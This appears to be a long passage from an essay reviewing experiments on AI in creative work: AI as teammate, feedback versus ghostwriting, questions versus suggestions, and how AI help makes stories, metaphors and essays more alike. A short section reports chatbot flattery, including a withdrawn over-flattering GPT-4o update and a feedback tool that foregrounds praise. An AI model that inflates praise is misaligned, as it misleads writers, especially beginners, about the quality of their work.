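Management researchers have mostly set the philosophical question aside and asked whether AI can do what a teammate does. For *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) ran a one-day online workshop in 2024 at Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company. They randomly assigned 776 professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants worked on real business needs, such as new products and packaging, and expert judges scored their proposals without knowing who had produced them or how.

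Pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than individuals without AI, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with AI therefore did about as well as two people without it, and took 16 per cent less time than one person without it. AI also did some of what a colleague from another department does. Without it, technical staff leaned towards technical ideas and commercial staff towards commercial ones, but with it the difference largely disappeared. A human partner still seemed to help produce the best proposals. Pairs with AI reached the top tenth about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 5.8 per cent for individuals without AI, while the gain for individuals with AI over those without it was not statistically significant.

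Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that AI can act as a genuine teammate. Their experiment shows that AI can replace a teammate's contribution to quality, but that does not by itself make it a teammate. The participants prompted the AI, and the experiment did not test whether it could take the initiative or share responsibility.

Many participants submitted proposals in which more than three-quarters of the sentences were the AI's, while others kept none of its sentences. People who kept at least some averaged nearly 19 prompts, so even the heaviest users often did more than copy one answer. Keeping most of the AI's sentences is close to ghostwriting, and keeping none is closer to using it as a soundboard, but both count as working with a "teammate" in the experiment.

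The emotional results need more caution. People with AI reported more enthusiasm and less anxiety and frustration than people working alone without it, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI can supply some of the social benefits of teamwork. But the AI groups had just had an hour's training in a new technology, while the others were trained only afterwards, and this may explain some of the excitement. Procter & Gamble also gave money to the Harvard institute involved, employed four of the paper's authors and had earlier paid another as a consultant.

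The AI agents in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) had much more of a co-worker's freedom. Ju and Aral randomly paired 2,234 people, each with either another person or an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and gave them 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The partners shared a chat window and a workspace. Every ten seconds the software prompted the agent to choose between sending a message, editing the text, picking or generating an image, and waiting. The agent could do everything a human partner could except submit an ad. Nobody told the participants what kind of partner they had, but 94.5 per cent of those with an agent said afterwards that they thought it was an AI.

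People working with the agent each submitted 50 per cent more ads than people in human pairs, although a human pair still produced more in total. Human pairs also had to agree on each submission, which may explain part of the difference in output per person. On a seven-point scale, independent raters scored the human–AI teams' text 0.32 points higher than the human pairs' and their images 0.14 points lower. The human–AI teams also wrote ads that were more alike. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the ads on X, where they appeared 4.9 million times, the two kinds of team did equally well overall.

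How the partners worked together bears more directly on the co-worker claim. People paired with an agent sent 56 per cent more messages than people paired with another person, but made 73 per cent fewer edits to the text themselves. Their messages were more often about the task and less often social. A typical request to the agent was for an image of a professional-looking person at a desk, while human partners apologised for being late and debated whether blue or green would look better. Human–AI teams that talked more about the task tended to make better ads, and those that talked more socially tended to make worse ones. Human pairs that talked more socially tended to make more ads.

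People mostly gave orders to an AI partner that had nearly the same powers as they did, and those who gave more orders got better results. This suggests that they were directing an assistant more than working with a peer. The agent was not quite a tool either, because people left much of the wording to it. Ju and Aral estimate that it wrote 58 per cent of the text, but they counted any sudden jump of more than ten characters as the agent's, so they would have credited it with text that people pasted in.

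The link between talk and quality is a correlation, and people already comfortable with AI may have been better at both. No participants worked alone, so the experiment cannot show how much the agent added to what one person would have done. The agent was also a 2024 model. Ju and Aral expect AI to get better at choosing images, and people might discuss more with an agent that has better judgement and give it fewer orders.

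### Teams of several agents

Newer systems give a person several AI agents with different roles. *Towards AI as Colleagues* (2025) presents one such system for generating ideas in structured stages, and argues that such agents can go from supporting the process to being colleagues in it. The writer of the ferry story might have one agent propose plot turns, another check the dates and a third read the story as a sceptical passenger would.

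When a person works with several agents, the first creative decision is which agents to put on the team. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) study this step in *Understanding Human–Multi-Agent Team Formation for Creative Work* and draw design lessons for teams that a human can orchestrate effectively. *Toward User-Orchestrated Human–Multi-Agent Teams for Co-Creation*, a position paper that builds on its authors' research with design practitioners, criticizes many current systems for aiming to finish tasks autonomously and leaving the human to write prompts or judge results. It argues that the person should be an active member of the team who can also keep it aligned with the purpose of the work as that purpose changes.

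"Orchestrate" implies that the person works with the agents but also leads them, as a conductor does with players, and here the person chooses every agent too. The agents contribute to the work but do not have equal status, which brings the proposal closer to Evans and colleagues than its talk of teams suggests. The agents also need to stop at the right moments, because someone who sees only the finished work cannot redirect it.

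### Does the label change who gets credit?

In October 2018 Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, more than forty times its estimate. The auction house's publicity described the picture as the creation of an artificial intelligence and not of a human mind. The Paris collective Obvious had selected and printed the image, and it kept the money. Obvious had apparently reused, with light changes, code that Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist and programmer, had put online. Neither Barrat nor the researchers who had invented the method received anything.

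Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, used the case to test whether the label given to AI affects how people assign credit. Participants read a short account of how an AI artwork was made, which described the AI either as a tool used by an artist or as an artist in its own right. They then rated how responsible each party was and divided $400,000, as an award if the work had sold well or as a fine if it had broken copyright law. The human parties were the artist who trained the algorithm, the curator who chose the picture, the technologist who wrote the learning algorithm and the "crowd" whose work the algorithm learned from.

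When the story presented the AI as an artist, participants held the AI and the technologist more responsible and the human artist less. They also gave more of the money to the technologist and less to the human artist. Under either description, they held the human artist most responsible. The story is about someone who trains an algorithm on chosen pictures, so the shift may be larger or smaller for someone who prompts a commercial image generator.

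The results only partly support Sarkar. The crowd came last under both descriptions, and its share of the money did not differ significantly between them, so calling the AI a tool did not help the hidden workers. In a companion study, people who saw the AI as more human-like held the crowd more responsible. But Epstein and colleagues had told every participant that the crowd existed, whereas Sarkar's complaint is that talk emphasising the algorithm, like the publicity for *Edmond de Belamy*, keeps the workers out of sight.

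Labelling the AI an artist reduced the human artist's share of a fine as well as their share of the praise. People who introduce an AI system as a co-author can therefore expect to lose some of the credit for a success, but they have a reason to describe it that way if they face a copyright complaint.

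## What is gained when AI only comments on the work?

An illustrator who draws every line herself and asks an AI only for comments has little reason to share the credit, whatever people call the AI. She can ask for as many rounds of comments as she likes, and nothing the AI produces goes straight into the work because she makes every change herself. But she also has to do all the drawing, which an AI could generate in seconds, so the AI helps her only if its comments are useful.

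### Four kinds of comment

Suppose the writer of the ferry story pastes in a complete draft. The AI could summarise it as the story of a man who ignores a warning. If she thought she had written about guilt, she learns that the guilt didn't come through, and she has to work out why. The AI could ask a question, such as who typed the list, and she would have to invent the answer. It could criticise the draft by pointing out that the storm takes up a third of the story and changes nothing, which hints at how to fix it. Or it could suggest an alternative in which the pilot's daughter finds the list first. If the writer uses that idea, the AI has contributed to the plot much as a co-worker would.

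*Towards Full Authorship with AI* (Kim, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) describes Textfocals, an early prototype that shows summaries, questions and advice in a sidebar of Microsoft Word. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 generates these comments about the paragraph the writer is working on. The program cannot change the text. Four university staff and professors tried it on their own drafts, which included a grant proposal and a blog post.

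When summarizing one short paragraph, the program listed "tagging the creator" among the important concepts. The writer had mentioned it only in passing and decided that it might deserve more space. The same writer also used the summaries to see how readers might misunderstand the piece. The program's questions sometimes missed the point because the model saw too little of the document and asked about things that the next paragraph explained. Current models can read a whole book at once, so this should happen less often now. The study had only four participants, too few to show whether the tool improves writing, and Kim and colleagues ran their comparison with an ordinary chatbot too inconsistently to draw firm conclusions from it.

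### Advertisements with a ghostwriter and a sounding board

In *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, Zenan Chen and Jason Chan compared using AI as a soundboard with using it as a ghostwriter. They asked experts and non-experts to write advertising copy. Some worked without AI, some had a language model draft the copy, and others wrote it themselves and got feedback from the model. Chen and Chan measured quality by the clicks the finished ads received on major social media platforms.

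Non-experts who got AI feedback wrote significantly better ads than non-experts without AI, and closed the gap with the experts. AI ghostwriting did not significantly help either group, and experts who used it did worse than experts without AI.

Chen and Chan attribute the harm to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first version one sees. Psychologists know it best from numerical estimates, where people's guesses shift towards an arbitrary figure. In the ad experiment, the anchor was the ghostwriter's draft. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) adds that a language model's first output tends to be a generic, high-probability solution, so experts who started from it explored fewer possibilities. This would explain why the draft harmed experts in particular, since they could have written a better ad alone, whereas non-experts might not have.

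When AI serves as a sounding board, writers draft first, so they have no AI draft to stay close to. Chen and Chan's text analysis showed that feedback brought the non-experts' ads closer in meaning to the experts'. *Harnessing Abundance* takes this as a sign that the comments led the non-experts to marketing techniques they would not have found on their own.

The experiment gives experts less reason to use AI as a soundboard. According to an earlier abstract, feedback improved ads in general, "especially for non-experts", but the published abstract limits the improvement to non-experts. An experienced copywriter can conclude that asking for comments is safer than asking for a draft, but has little reason to expect more clicks from it.

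Clicks record what real readers did, but they measure whether a line of copy briefly catches a stranger's attention, and a novelist or painter usually wants something else. Models have also improved a great deal since the experiment. Better first drafts may do experts less harm, though people may also find a good draft harder to abandon than a bad one.

### Questions did better than suggestions

*Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2025) reports two experiments that help to show which kind of comment is most useful. In the first, 486 people in the UK had to find a new use for a feature of a car, such as its cameras or speakers. One group worked alone and another could chat freely with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The other three groups first wrote down an idea of their own. For one of these groups, the model then rewrote the idea. For another, it suggested three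 alternatives and later three ways to develop the chosen idea. For the last, it used facts about car parts and analogies from other fields to draw out alternatives, then asked questions about the one the participant picked.

Four people from the innovation department of a large car manufacturer rated each idea for originality and usefulness. Maier and colleagues measured diversity by how far each idea lay from the average of the others in its group, using numerical representations of the texts. Participants rated how far the idea felt like their own and how much mental effort it had taken. The averages were:

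| Help from the AI | Quality | Diversity | Ownership (1–7) | Effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Rewriting | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |

Only rewriting and questions produced significantly better ideas than working alone, by 0.55 and 0.36 standard deviations. Rewriting took the least effort but made the ideas more alike. Maier and colleagues also read 20 conversations from each AI group whose members had started with their own idea. In the rewriting group, 90 per cent of people accepted the model's version without developing it further. People who received suggestions did little more, as a quarter added nothing and another 55 per cent added only small details. Most people who answered questions developed their ideas substantially,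 and 40 per cent added something new. One participant had proposed using car cameras for video calls, then turned the idea into a system for detecting threats after the model mentioned that the cameras also work in low light and infrared.

In that exchange the model supplied a fact as well as a question, so some of the questions group's advantage may come from the information. The group also reported about as much effort as the people who worked alone, as one would expect if they were still doing the thinking themselves.

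A second experiment asked 640 people to invent a product for university students that would sell for less than £40. Students rated the ideas. This time, questions and one-step rewriting improved quality equally, by about half a standard deviation, while suggestions again made almost no difference. People who answered questions felt more ownership of their ideas than those whose ideas the AI rewrote. Suggestions kept the ideas more varied than rewriting did, and did better on this measure than in the first experiment.

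Maier and colleagues think suggestions fall short because they are fully worked out, so people fixate on them, while an open question leaves room for interpretation. If so, a suggestion anchors people as a ghostwritten draft does, only on a smaller scale.

In writing, there is much more evidence about how an AI's questions change the writer's experience than about how they change the text. *LLM Asks, You Write* (Chen, Rau and Ma, 2025) describes a study in which 16 people at Tsinghua University wrote two short pieces about everyday life, in up to ten minutes each. For one piece, they prompted the Chinese model Qwen as they liked. For the other, the model asked questions and offered ideas when needed, while the participants did the writing. With questions, they spent 57 per cent of their time writing, against 39 per cent with prompting, and reported more agency, ownership and self-expression.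 They also assigned the AI less responsibility for the text, 23 points compared with 37 on a scale where 50 would mean an even split. Two days later, they judged the text they had written with questions to be more authentic.

Chen and colleagues found about the same mental workload in both conditions, whereas Maier and colleagues found that questions took more effort than rewriting. The ten-minute limit may have hidden a difference, and prompting a chatbot takes more work than receiving one rewritten idea. Nobody rated the quality of the texts, so Chen and colleagues show that questions get people to write more of the text themselves and feel better about it, but not that the text improves.

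Asking questions can also give the AI more initiative. A writer who answers whatever the program asks, in the order it asks, still chooses every sentence but no longer sets the agenda. *CoWriter* (2026) presents a system that goes much further, leading the whole process of writing a document with methods that expert writers use while continually involving the person. Participants reported more engagement and ownership than with a strong comparison system, and both they and outside readers preferred the documents written with CoWriter. The participants were students and graduates, who may welcome being led through an unfamiliar process. An experienced novelist might not want a program to decide when the outline is finished.

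### Alternatives that did not help designers

Designers often have to reconsider what a problem is about before they try to solve it. If office workers complain about slow lifts, and faster lifts would be unsafe, the designer can treat boredom as the problem and improve the waiting area. Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing*, tested whether LLMs help with this in a study of 280 people with design experience and found no benefit. Reframing had looked like an ideal use for a soundboard, since the designer needs another perspective more than a finished product.

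The problems were everyday social ones, such as a growing office whose staff can no longer agree on where to have lunch together. One group of designers worked alone. Another had OpenAI's GPT-4o generate new ways of seeing the problem at the press of a button. A third went through a nine-step method from design research, with the model filling in each step, and a fourth chatted freely with ChatGPT. Fifteen designers with a strong grasp of reframing then rated the results without knowing how anyone had worked. Their ratings for novelty and usefulness did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

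Using AI did not reduce the designers' sense of agency or ownership. But 93 of the 218 who used AI reported difficulty building on its ideas, most often because the ideas were not new. One designer said the model could not understand why the shared lunch mattered to people, or why they might want to keep it casual.

Shin and colleagues also conclude that AI widened the gap between stronger and weaker designers. Among AI users, those who did well in a short quiz on reframing produced 12.5 per cent more novel results than the others, while the group without AI showed no significant difference. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the group without AI contained only 18 high scorers, compared with 61 among the AI users, so the experiment could easily have missed a similar gap there.

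The result conflicts with the ad experiment less than it first seems to, because the model had a different role in each. Chen and Chan's non-experts wrote a draft, and the model commented on it. In Shin and colleagues' experiment, the model mainly supplied alternatives, which designers could submit without writing anything first. This experiment and those of Maier and colleagues are therefore evidence against alternatives as the main form of help, but none of them tested critique of a finished piece. Shin and colleagues also used a model from 2024, and a newer one might produce ideas that designers find worth building on.

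### Digital artists and AI feedback

Visual artists have long learned from critique, but many distrust generative AI. *Artly* (Rajabli, Wiethoff and Zhang, 2026) presents a feedback tool for them that does none of the drawing. An artist uploads an unfinished illustration and adds reference images, from which the program extracts style labels such as "warm tones". The artist can edit these labels, so that the program judges the picture against the intended style. It comments on anatomy, perspective, composition, rendering and colour, first briefly and then, if the artist wants, in detail with step-by-step instructions. Tutorials by Rajabli, a professional digital artist, accompany the comments.

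Thirty-eight artists tried an AI feedback tool on their own pictures for about half an hour. Their average age was 22, and most had at least three years' experience. In their written answers, 25 said the feedback had helped them, mainly by showing them mistakes and new directions. One artist said that after hours of staring at the same piece, it becomes impossible to see what is wrong with it. Twenty said the tool had made them reconsider their attitude to AI, often because they had never seen AI used to support an artist. Eleven said the tool did nothing about their main worries, such as copyright and the replacement of artists.

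The most skilled artists were less impressed. All three people who said the feedback was unhelpful rated themselves as professional or advanced, while everyone who called it specific or insightful was a beginner or intermediate. One professional wrote that there was "no way of telling if the AI understands what your vision really is". Rajabli and colleagues suspect that better models will not fully solve this. Experts have very particular intentions that they find hard to put into words, and a model cannot comment on an intention it has not been given. This fits the ad experiment, where the published gain was for non-experts, although only three of the 38 described themselves as professionals.

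Rajabli recruited the participants from his own online following, which probably made them more favourable. The results are also the artists' own opinions. Four sent in their pictures from before and after the session, but nobody assessed whether the feedback had improved the pictures. The study by Shin and colleagues gives a reason to be careful with such opinions, because its designers rated all three kinds of AI help as good support for creative work although none had improved the results.

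### Flattery and convention

People can like feedback because it is useful or because it is kind. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of the answers, and people tend to rate agreement and praise highly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. A flattering model may praise a dull chapter instead of telling the writer that it is dull.

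None of the experiments above measured flattery, but *Artly* shows how a program's design could introduce it. The first screen of feedback summarises only the picture's strengths, and the artist has to open the details to see what to improve. The gentle tone was part of the appeal, and one artist was glad to learn without feeling belittled. But an advanced artist complained that the program had suggested few changes to a picture that clearly needed work. A beginner might have believed the praise, so the people who seem to gain most from AI feedback are also the least able to notice when it is too generous.

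Some kinds of comment leave less room for flattery. When the AI summarizes the ferry story as a man ignoring a warning, or asks who typed the list, it gives no verdict that it could inflate. The question "Is this any good?" leaves the most room for flattery, and it is probably what many writers want to ask.

Even honest feedback can push work towards the conventional. The non-experts' ads improved by becoming more like the experts' ads, because the experts knew what gets clicks, but in art, becoming more like established work may be a loss. One *Artly* participant, who usually painted in muted colours, planned to try vibrant accents after reading the program's feedback on how they could benefit that style. This may have been good advice for that picture, but if the same model gives it to thousands of people, muted palettes will become rarer without anyone having asked for it. Another participant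 worried that AI would "only funnel my choice into one direction".

Letting artists define their own style, as Rajabli and colleagues did, is a sensible defence, but the professionals in their study still felt that the program adapted poorly to them. Having the model ask questions may be a better defence. In the first experiment by Maier and colleagues, people's ideas became more distinctive after they answered the model's questions and less distinctive after its suggestions or rewriting.

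### When comments turn into drafting

A comment such as "make this paragraph flow more logically" leaves the hard part to the writer, who may well ask the AI for an example. This happened even in the small Textfocals trial. One participant wanted the program to demonstrate its advice, another repeatedly copied comments into a separate chatbot to get examples, and someone tried rewriting one of the prompts so that the model would improve the text directly. Kim and colleagues concluded that advice on clarity should come with examples, which is reasonable for a writer who does not understand the advice. But an example based on the writer's own paragraph is a rewritten paragraph that the writer can simply paste in.

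Other systems are designed to draft as well as comment. Chen and colleagues' questioning program would also polish the finished draft on request. *Artly* offered half its users generated variations of their own illustrations as references, watermarked so that nobody would submit one as finished work. Only eight of the 20 artists with this option used it, and they looked at the written feedback somewhat less often than the others.

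A writer can also move gradually from asking for comments to asking for rewrites. She might accept a rewritten sentence in the ferry story, then a paragraph, and then ask for the whole second scene with the problems fixed. By then she is approving AI drafts, and working that way led to weaker stories and less enjoyment in Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment. Software can deliberately make this harder by refusing to write, but Textfocals users got round that with a second window. With a general chatbot, the only safeguard is her own decision to ask for comments and write the changes herself.

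## Which part of the work does a human need to keep?

Writers keep all of the work if they only ask AI for comments, and hardly any if they only approve its drafts. Most people who write with AI are somewhere in between and have to decide which steps to hand over. A choice that suits one writer may not suit readers in general, because AI can make each story a little better while making all of them more alike.

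### Three ways to divide a short story

Hosanagar and Ahn had 285 students write two 1,000-word stories, one a day, in 105-minute sessions. Everyone wrote without AI on the first day and used ChatGPT 3.5 on the second, under one of three randomly assigned arrangements. The Human Confirmation group could only accept or reject ChatGPT's work, the Human Creativity group supplied the idea and outline, and the Copilot group shared every step with ChatGPT. These arrangements come close to ghostwriting, the tool model and the co-worker model, respectively. Two fellow students and two people recruited elsewhere in the university rated each story from 1 to 7.

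Students reported spending 36 per cent less time on the second story than on the first, and groups that handed over more steps did not save reliably more time. Drafting took 69 per cent less time, but editing took longer. Since everyone wrote without AI first, practice may explain part of the saving.

In an earlier version of the paper, the Human Confirmation stories scored 0.34 and 0.32 points below those of the other two groups on the seven-point scale. The later version, in *PNAS Nexus*, measures how each student's ratings changed from the first day to the second, to account for differences in ability. On this measure, the Human Confirmation group fell 0.43 points behind the Copilot group, about a third of a standard deviation. It fell 0.27 points behind the Human Creativity group, a gap that chance could plausibly explain (P = 0.079). The evidence that approving is worse than working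 together throughout is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is worse than outlining a story for ChatGPT to write. The Human Creativity and Copilot groups did about equally well.

Under Human Confirmation, the stories were worse mainly in interest and coherence. The average rating for interest fell from 4.96 for the stories the students had written alone to 4.72 for the ones they produced with ChatGPT, a small drop that was only just statistically significant.

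The Human Confirmation group also liked the process less. Their rating of how far it let them achieve what they wanted fell from 5.10 to 4.31, with no comparable fall in the other groups. One student felt "super removed from the content of the story". But when Hosanagar and Ahn compared the groups' changes from one day to the next, the differences in satisfaction were not statistically significant. The clearer evidence is that the group was less satisfied on the second day itself.

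Hosanagar and Ahn also measured how similar the stories in each group were. They had GPT-4o label the genres, and they compared each story with the average of the others in its group, much as Maier and colleagues did with ideas for car features. A similarity of 1 would mean that the stories were identical on this measure.

| Arrangement | Similarity of content | Similarity of genres | Genres per story |
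|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI (first day) | 0.647 | 0.532 | 3.45 |
| Human Creativity | 0.710 | 0.533 | 3.55 |
| Copilot | 0.743 | 0.527 | 3.76 |
| Human Confirmation | 0.779 | 0.592 | 4.07 |

Each Human Confirmation story mixed more genres than the other stories did, so it might have looked more inventive on its own. But ChatGPT led different students to similar mixtures, with more fantasy, crime and science fiction and fewer of the young-adult stories that students had often written alone. Of the three AI groups, the students who found their own ideas wrote the most varied stories. Searching for an idea with ChatGPT reduced variety somewhat but did not lower the ratings.

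### Why approving drafts did worst

Rejecting a draft gives the program little information. Suppose ChatGPT ends a story by revealing that the ferry pilot dreamed the whole thing. A student who can only reject this might next get an ending in which the pilot has lost his memory. Each rejection rules out only one story. Adding five words, "his daughter typed the list", would narrow the possibilities more than a long run of rejections. One student in the Human Confirmation group, whose instructions forbade such suggestions, struggled to redirect the plot "without giving it ideas/examples/nudges".

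The students' accounts of their work also suggest that the early steps are the part a human needs to keep. Hosanagar and Ahn had a language model sort 270 essays in which students reflected on the experiment, and a person checked a fifth of them. In the Human Confirmation group, 80 per cent wrote that the AI had come up with the idea, while 78 per cent of the Human Creativity group wrote that they had come up with it themselves. The groups differed mainly in who had decided what the story would be about, and not notably in how they used AI for drafting or how often they revised their prompts.

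Better writers also had little use for their skill when approving drafts. Students who had written strong stories alone did worse under Human Confirmation than under the other arrangements, much as AI drafts had harmed the experts in the advertising experiment. Weaker writers gained the most in all three groups, but some of that gain may have happened without AI, since people who do unusually badly one day tend to do better the next.

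The instructions were stricter than most real work, since someone approving a story at home can also suggest changes. Hosanagar and Ahn treat the Human Confirmation result as a warning about what can happen when the human role shrinks to prompting and approval. But Cambridge Judge Business School's *How human-AI interaction becomes more creative* (2025) reports that working through many rounds did not by itself make people and AI more creative together. They did improve when they had instructions on developing ideas together.

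The experiment shows that students needed a real share in the work, but not which share was essential. No group worked the other way round, with ChatGPT supplying the idea and the student writing the story, so the experiment cannot establish that people should keep the idea and outline and hand over the prose. Hosanagar and Ahn themselves suggest that having meaningful control may matter more than when a person exercises it.

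### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked people to write short stories online and gave some of them story ideas from a large language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas higher, so a story can benefit from an idea its writer did not have. But those stories were also more similar to each other than the stories written without AI ideas.

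An invented example shows how both can happen. Five writers each write a story about the ferry pilot, and readers rate the stories from 1 to 7. The writers then start again, and an AI offers them all the same twist, that the list is dated next year. Four of them take it.

| Writer | Twist without AI | Rating | Twist with AI | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The ferry never sailed | 2 | Next year's date | 4 |
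| B | His brother used his name | 3 | Next year's date | 5 |
| C | The town wants him gone | 4 | Next year's date | 5 |
| D | He wrote the list himself | 5 | Next year's date | 5 |
| E | The dead need a pilot | 6 | The dead need a pilot | 6 |

With AI, the average rating rises from 4 to 5, and nobody's rating falls. But six of the ten possible pairs among the five stories now share a twist, compared with none without AI. A reader who sees only one story meets its clever twist for the first time and rates it accordingly. A magazine editor who reads all five has two twists to choose from instead of five, and the best story is no better than before.

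Writers A, B and C each gain by taking the AI's idea, whatever the others do. People who read many stories lose out, but a writer's own ratings do not show this, so asking each writer whether AI helped would miss the problem.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger, more recent experiment, though with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In March 2026, 644 people wrote metaphors for things like the messiest room they had ever lived in, each with a short explanation. About half were native English speakers, and the others had 34 different first languages. Some people wrote alone. Others saw five metaphors from GPT-4o before writing. The rest wrote their own metaphor first, and GPT-4o then offered explanations of it. Another 351 people rated the results without knowing whether anyone had used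 AI.

Seeing AI metaphors raised ratings for how fitting and well explained writers' metaphors were by three to four points out of 100. It also raised native speakers' ratings for novelty and surprise by nearly five points, but did not reliably change non-native speakers' novelty ratings. Metaphors within each group became more alike, with the similarity score rising from 0.421 to 0.457 among native speakers and from 0.398 to 0.451 among non-native speakers. When writers came up with their own metaphors and used AI only for the explanation, the scores were 0.426 and 0.409, close to those of people who wrote alone.

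The non-native speakers started with more varied metaphors than native speakers, but after seeing GPT-4o's suggestions they no longer had a detectable advantage. The language people use with the AI may also matter. Some non-native speakers worked with it in their first language and had it translate the result, and their metaphors were the most varied of any group that used AI. But only 84 people did this, all by choice, and Dong and Yakura treat the result as exploratory.

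The gains in novelty were mostly among the weakest metaphors. Among non-native speakers, only about the lowest fifth improved. Native speakers gained 7.5 points at the lower end of the range and 4.5 near the top. Dong and Yakura conclude that AI ideas improve the weakest metaphors but not the best ones. That seems right for the non-native speakers but too strong for the native speakers, whose best metaphors also improved.

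Native speakers who used AI only for the explanation got higher ratings without losing variety. Non-native speakers did not reliably get higher ratings this way, so they had little personal reason to prefer it. If writers choose whatever earns them the best ratings, many will take the AI's ideas even where that reduces the variety of what everyone produces.

### Keeping the idea does not keep the wording

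When people wrote their own metaphors first and used GPT-4o only to explain them, the metaphors stayed varied but the explanations did not. When Dong and Yakura compared the metaphors and explanations together, these people's work was about as uniform as that of people who had taken ideas from GPT-4o. A writer who comes up with her own plot but has AI write the prose may end up with much the same style as everyone else.

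The AI can also change what the writer means. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five wrote without AI, and 55 could use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, as they liked. Roughly half of those with access used it little or only for information and advice, and their essays resembled those of people without it. The heavy users' essays clustered together, away from the others, and were about 69 per cent more likely to stay neutral on the question. Heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied as people who wrote without AI.

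People chose how much to use the AI, so these comparisons do not show that heavy use caused the neutrality. Someone with no strong opinion about money and happiness might both let the AI write more and end up with a neutral essay.

Abdulhai and colleagues avoided this problem in another test, using essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. The students made fairly small changes that took their essays in different directions. The models made larger changes that moved all the essays in much the same direction, to a style and content unlike any of the human-written ones.

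AI edits could change a student's argument even when the instruction was to correct the grammar. One student had argued that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason, yet the edited sentence still concludes that America is not ready. Minimal edits also removed 31 to 56 per cent of the pronouns, and with them much of the first-person writing.

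These were argumentative essays, and the finding may not apply equally to fiction, where a model might keep more of a narrator's voice if the writer asked it to. But the result weakens the idea that the last steps are safe to delegate because they are mechanical. If the ferry pilot tells his own story, removing "I" from half his sentences changes the character. The writer has to compare the edited version with her own, sentence by sentence, or make the corrections herself.

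### Paying people to be original

Participants in online experiments often have little reason to care whether their work stands out, unlike novelists or advertising agencies. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, therefore tested whether people who wanted to be original could use AI without their work becoming more alike. They ran two experiments with GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025. In one, 200 people wrote stories of 250 to 350 words, and in the other, 400 people wrote a short sales pitch for a digital camera.

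In each experiment, half of the participants had a chatbot beside their text and had to use it at least once, while the others wrote alone. Within each group, half could earn a bonus for originality compared with everyone else, and the other half for meeting a standard of technical quality. Everyone had up to five minutes to plan without AI before starting the stories.

Most people with AI asked for at least one complete draft, 91 per cent of them in the story experiment and 83 per cent in the other. The drafts were very similar, and many of the stories began with someone waking up. The participants then revised the drafts, asked for new ones or wrote their own text. On average, the AI's first drafts were 43 per cent more similar to one another than the participants' final texts were. The final texts were still less varied than those written without AI, and significantly so in 19 of 28 comparisons.

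Among people using AI, those competing for an originality bonus wrote more varied camera pitches than those aiming for a technical quality bonus, on six of the seven measures that Jo and Raghavan used to compare content and style. In the smaller story experiment, most results pointed the same way but were not statistically significant. With either bonus, AI users' writing was still less varied than that of people writing alone.

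People competing for originality kept less of the AI's wording. In the camera experiment, typically 67 per cent of their three-word phrases came from the AI, compared with 87 per cent for people aiming for quality. In the story experiment, people who asked the AI for drafts and advice but kept little of its text wrote stories about as varied as those of people without AI. More careful prompting seemed to help less. In the same experiment, participants who wanted to be original spent up to 50 per cent more time on their prompts without a matching gain in variety. Jo and Raghavan think most of the recovered variety came from people's own edits.

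This part of the analysis is descriptive because people decided for themselves how much to copy, and those who copied little may have been more original writers to begin with. People with more experience using AI kept more of its text, and their work was more alike, perhaps because they trusted the AI more.

Texts by people competing for originality also scored somewhat lower on technical quality, while access to AI raised the scores under both kinds of bonus. GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model, gave these scores, and a person checked a sample of 40 stories. The scores measured organisation and technique in the stories, and information and communication in the pitches, so a surprising story could lose points for the untidiness that made it interesting.

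If the magazine in the example of the five ferry stories created this kind of competition by taking only one story with each twist, writers B and C would have a reason to reject the AI's idea or change it until nobody else had anything like it. They would have no such reason in a market that rewards good-enough work delivered quickly.

### Would using different programs help?

Using several AI programs may not stop writers' stories from growing alike, because the programs themselves are alike. Singla and colleagues describe what researchers call an "Artificial Hivemind" effect, in which a model repeats itself across its answers and different models also give similar ones. They add that the later stages of training, which usually make a model more accurate, tend to make its answers less diverse. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave verbal creativity tests to 22 commercial chatbots and 102 people,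 according to PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*. Jo and Raghavan cite this work as evidence that models tend to give very similar answers even when people prompt them separately.

To get more varied metaphors from AI, Dong and Yakura instructed three models to write as someone with the same age, education, first language and other characteristics as each person in their experiment. Each model's metaphors were still more alike than those of any human group, including the people who had seen GPT-4o's ideas. The most varied set, from the 2026 model Claude Sonnet 4.6, was about 75 per cent as varied as the metaphors people wrote alone. Making a model's word choices more random helped up to a point. At the highest setting, GPT-4o mini's text was more varied, but about one word in seven was gibberish.

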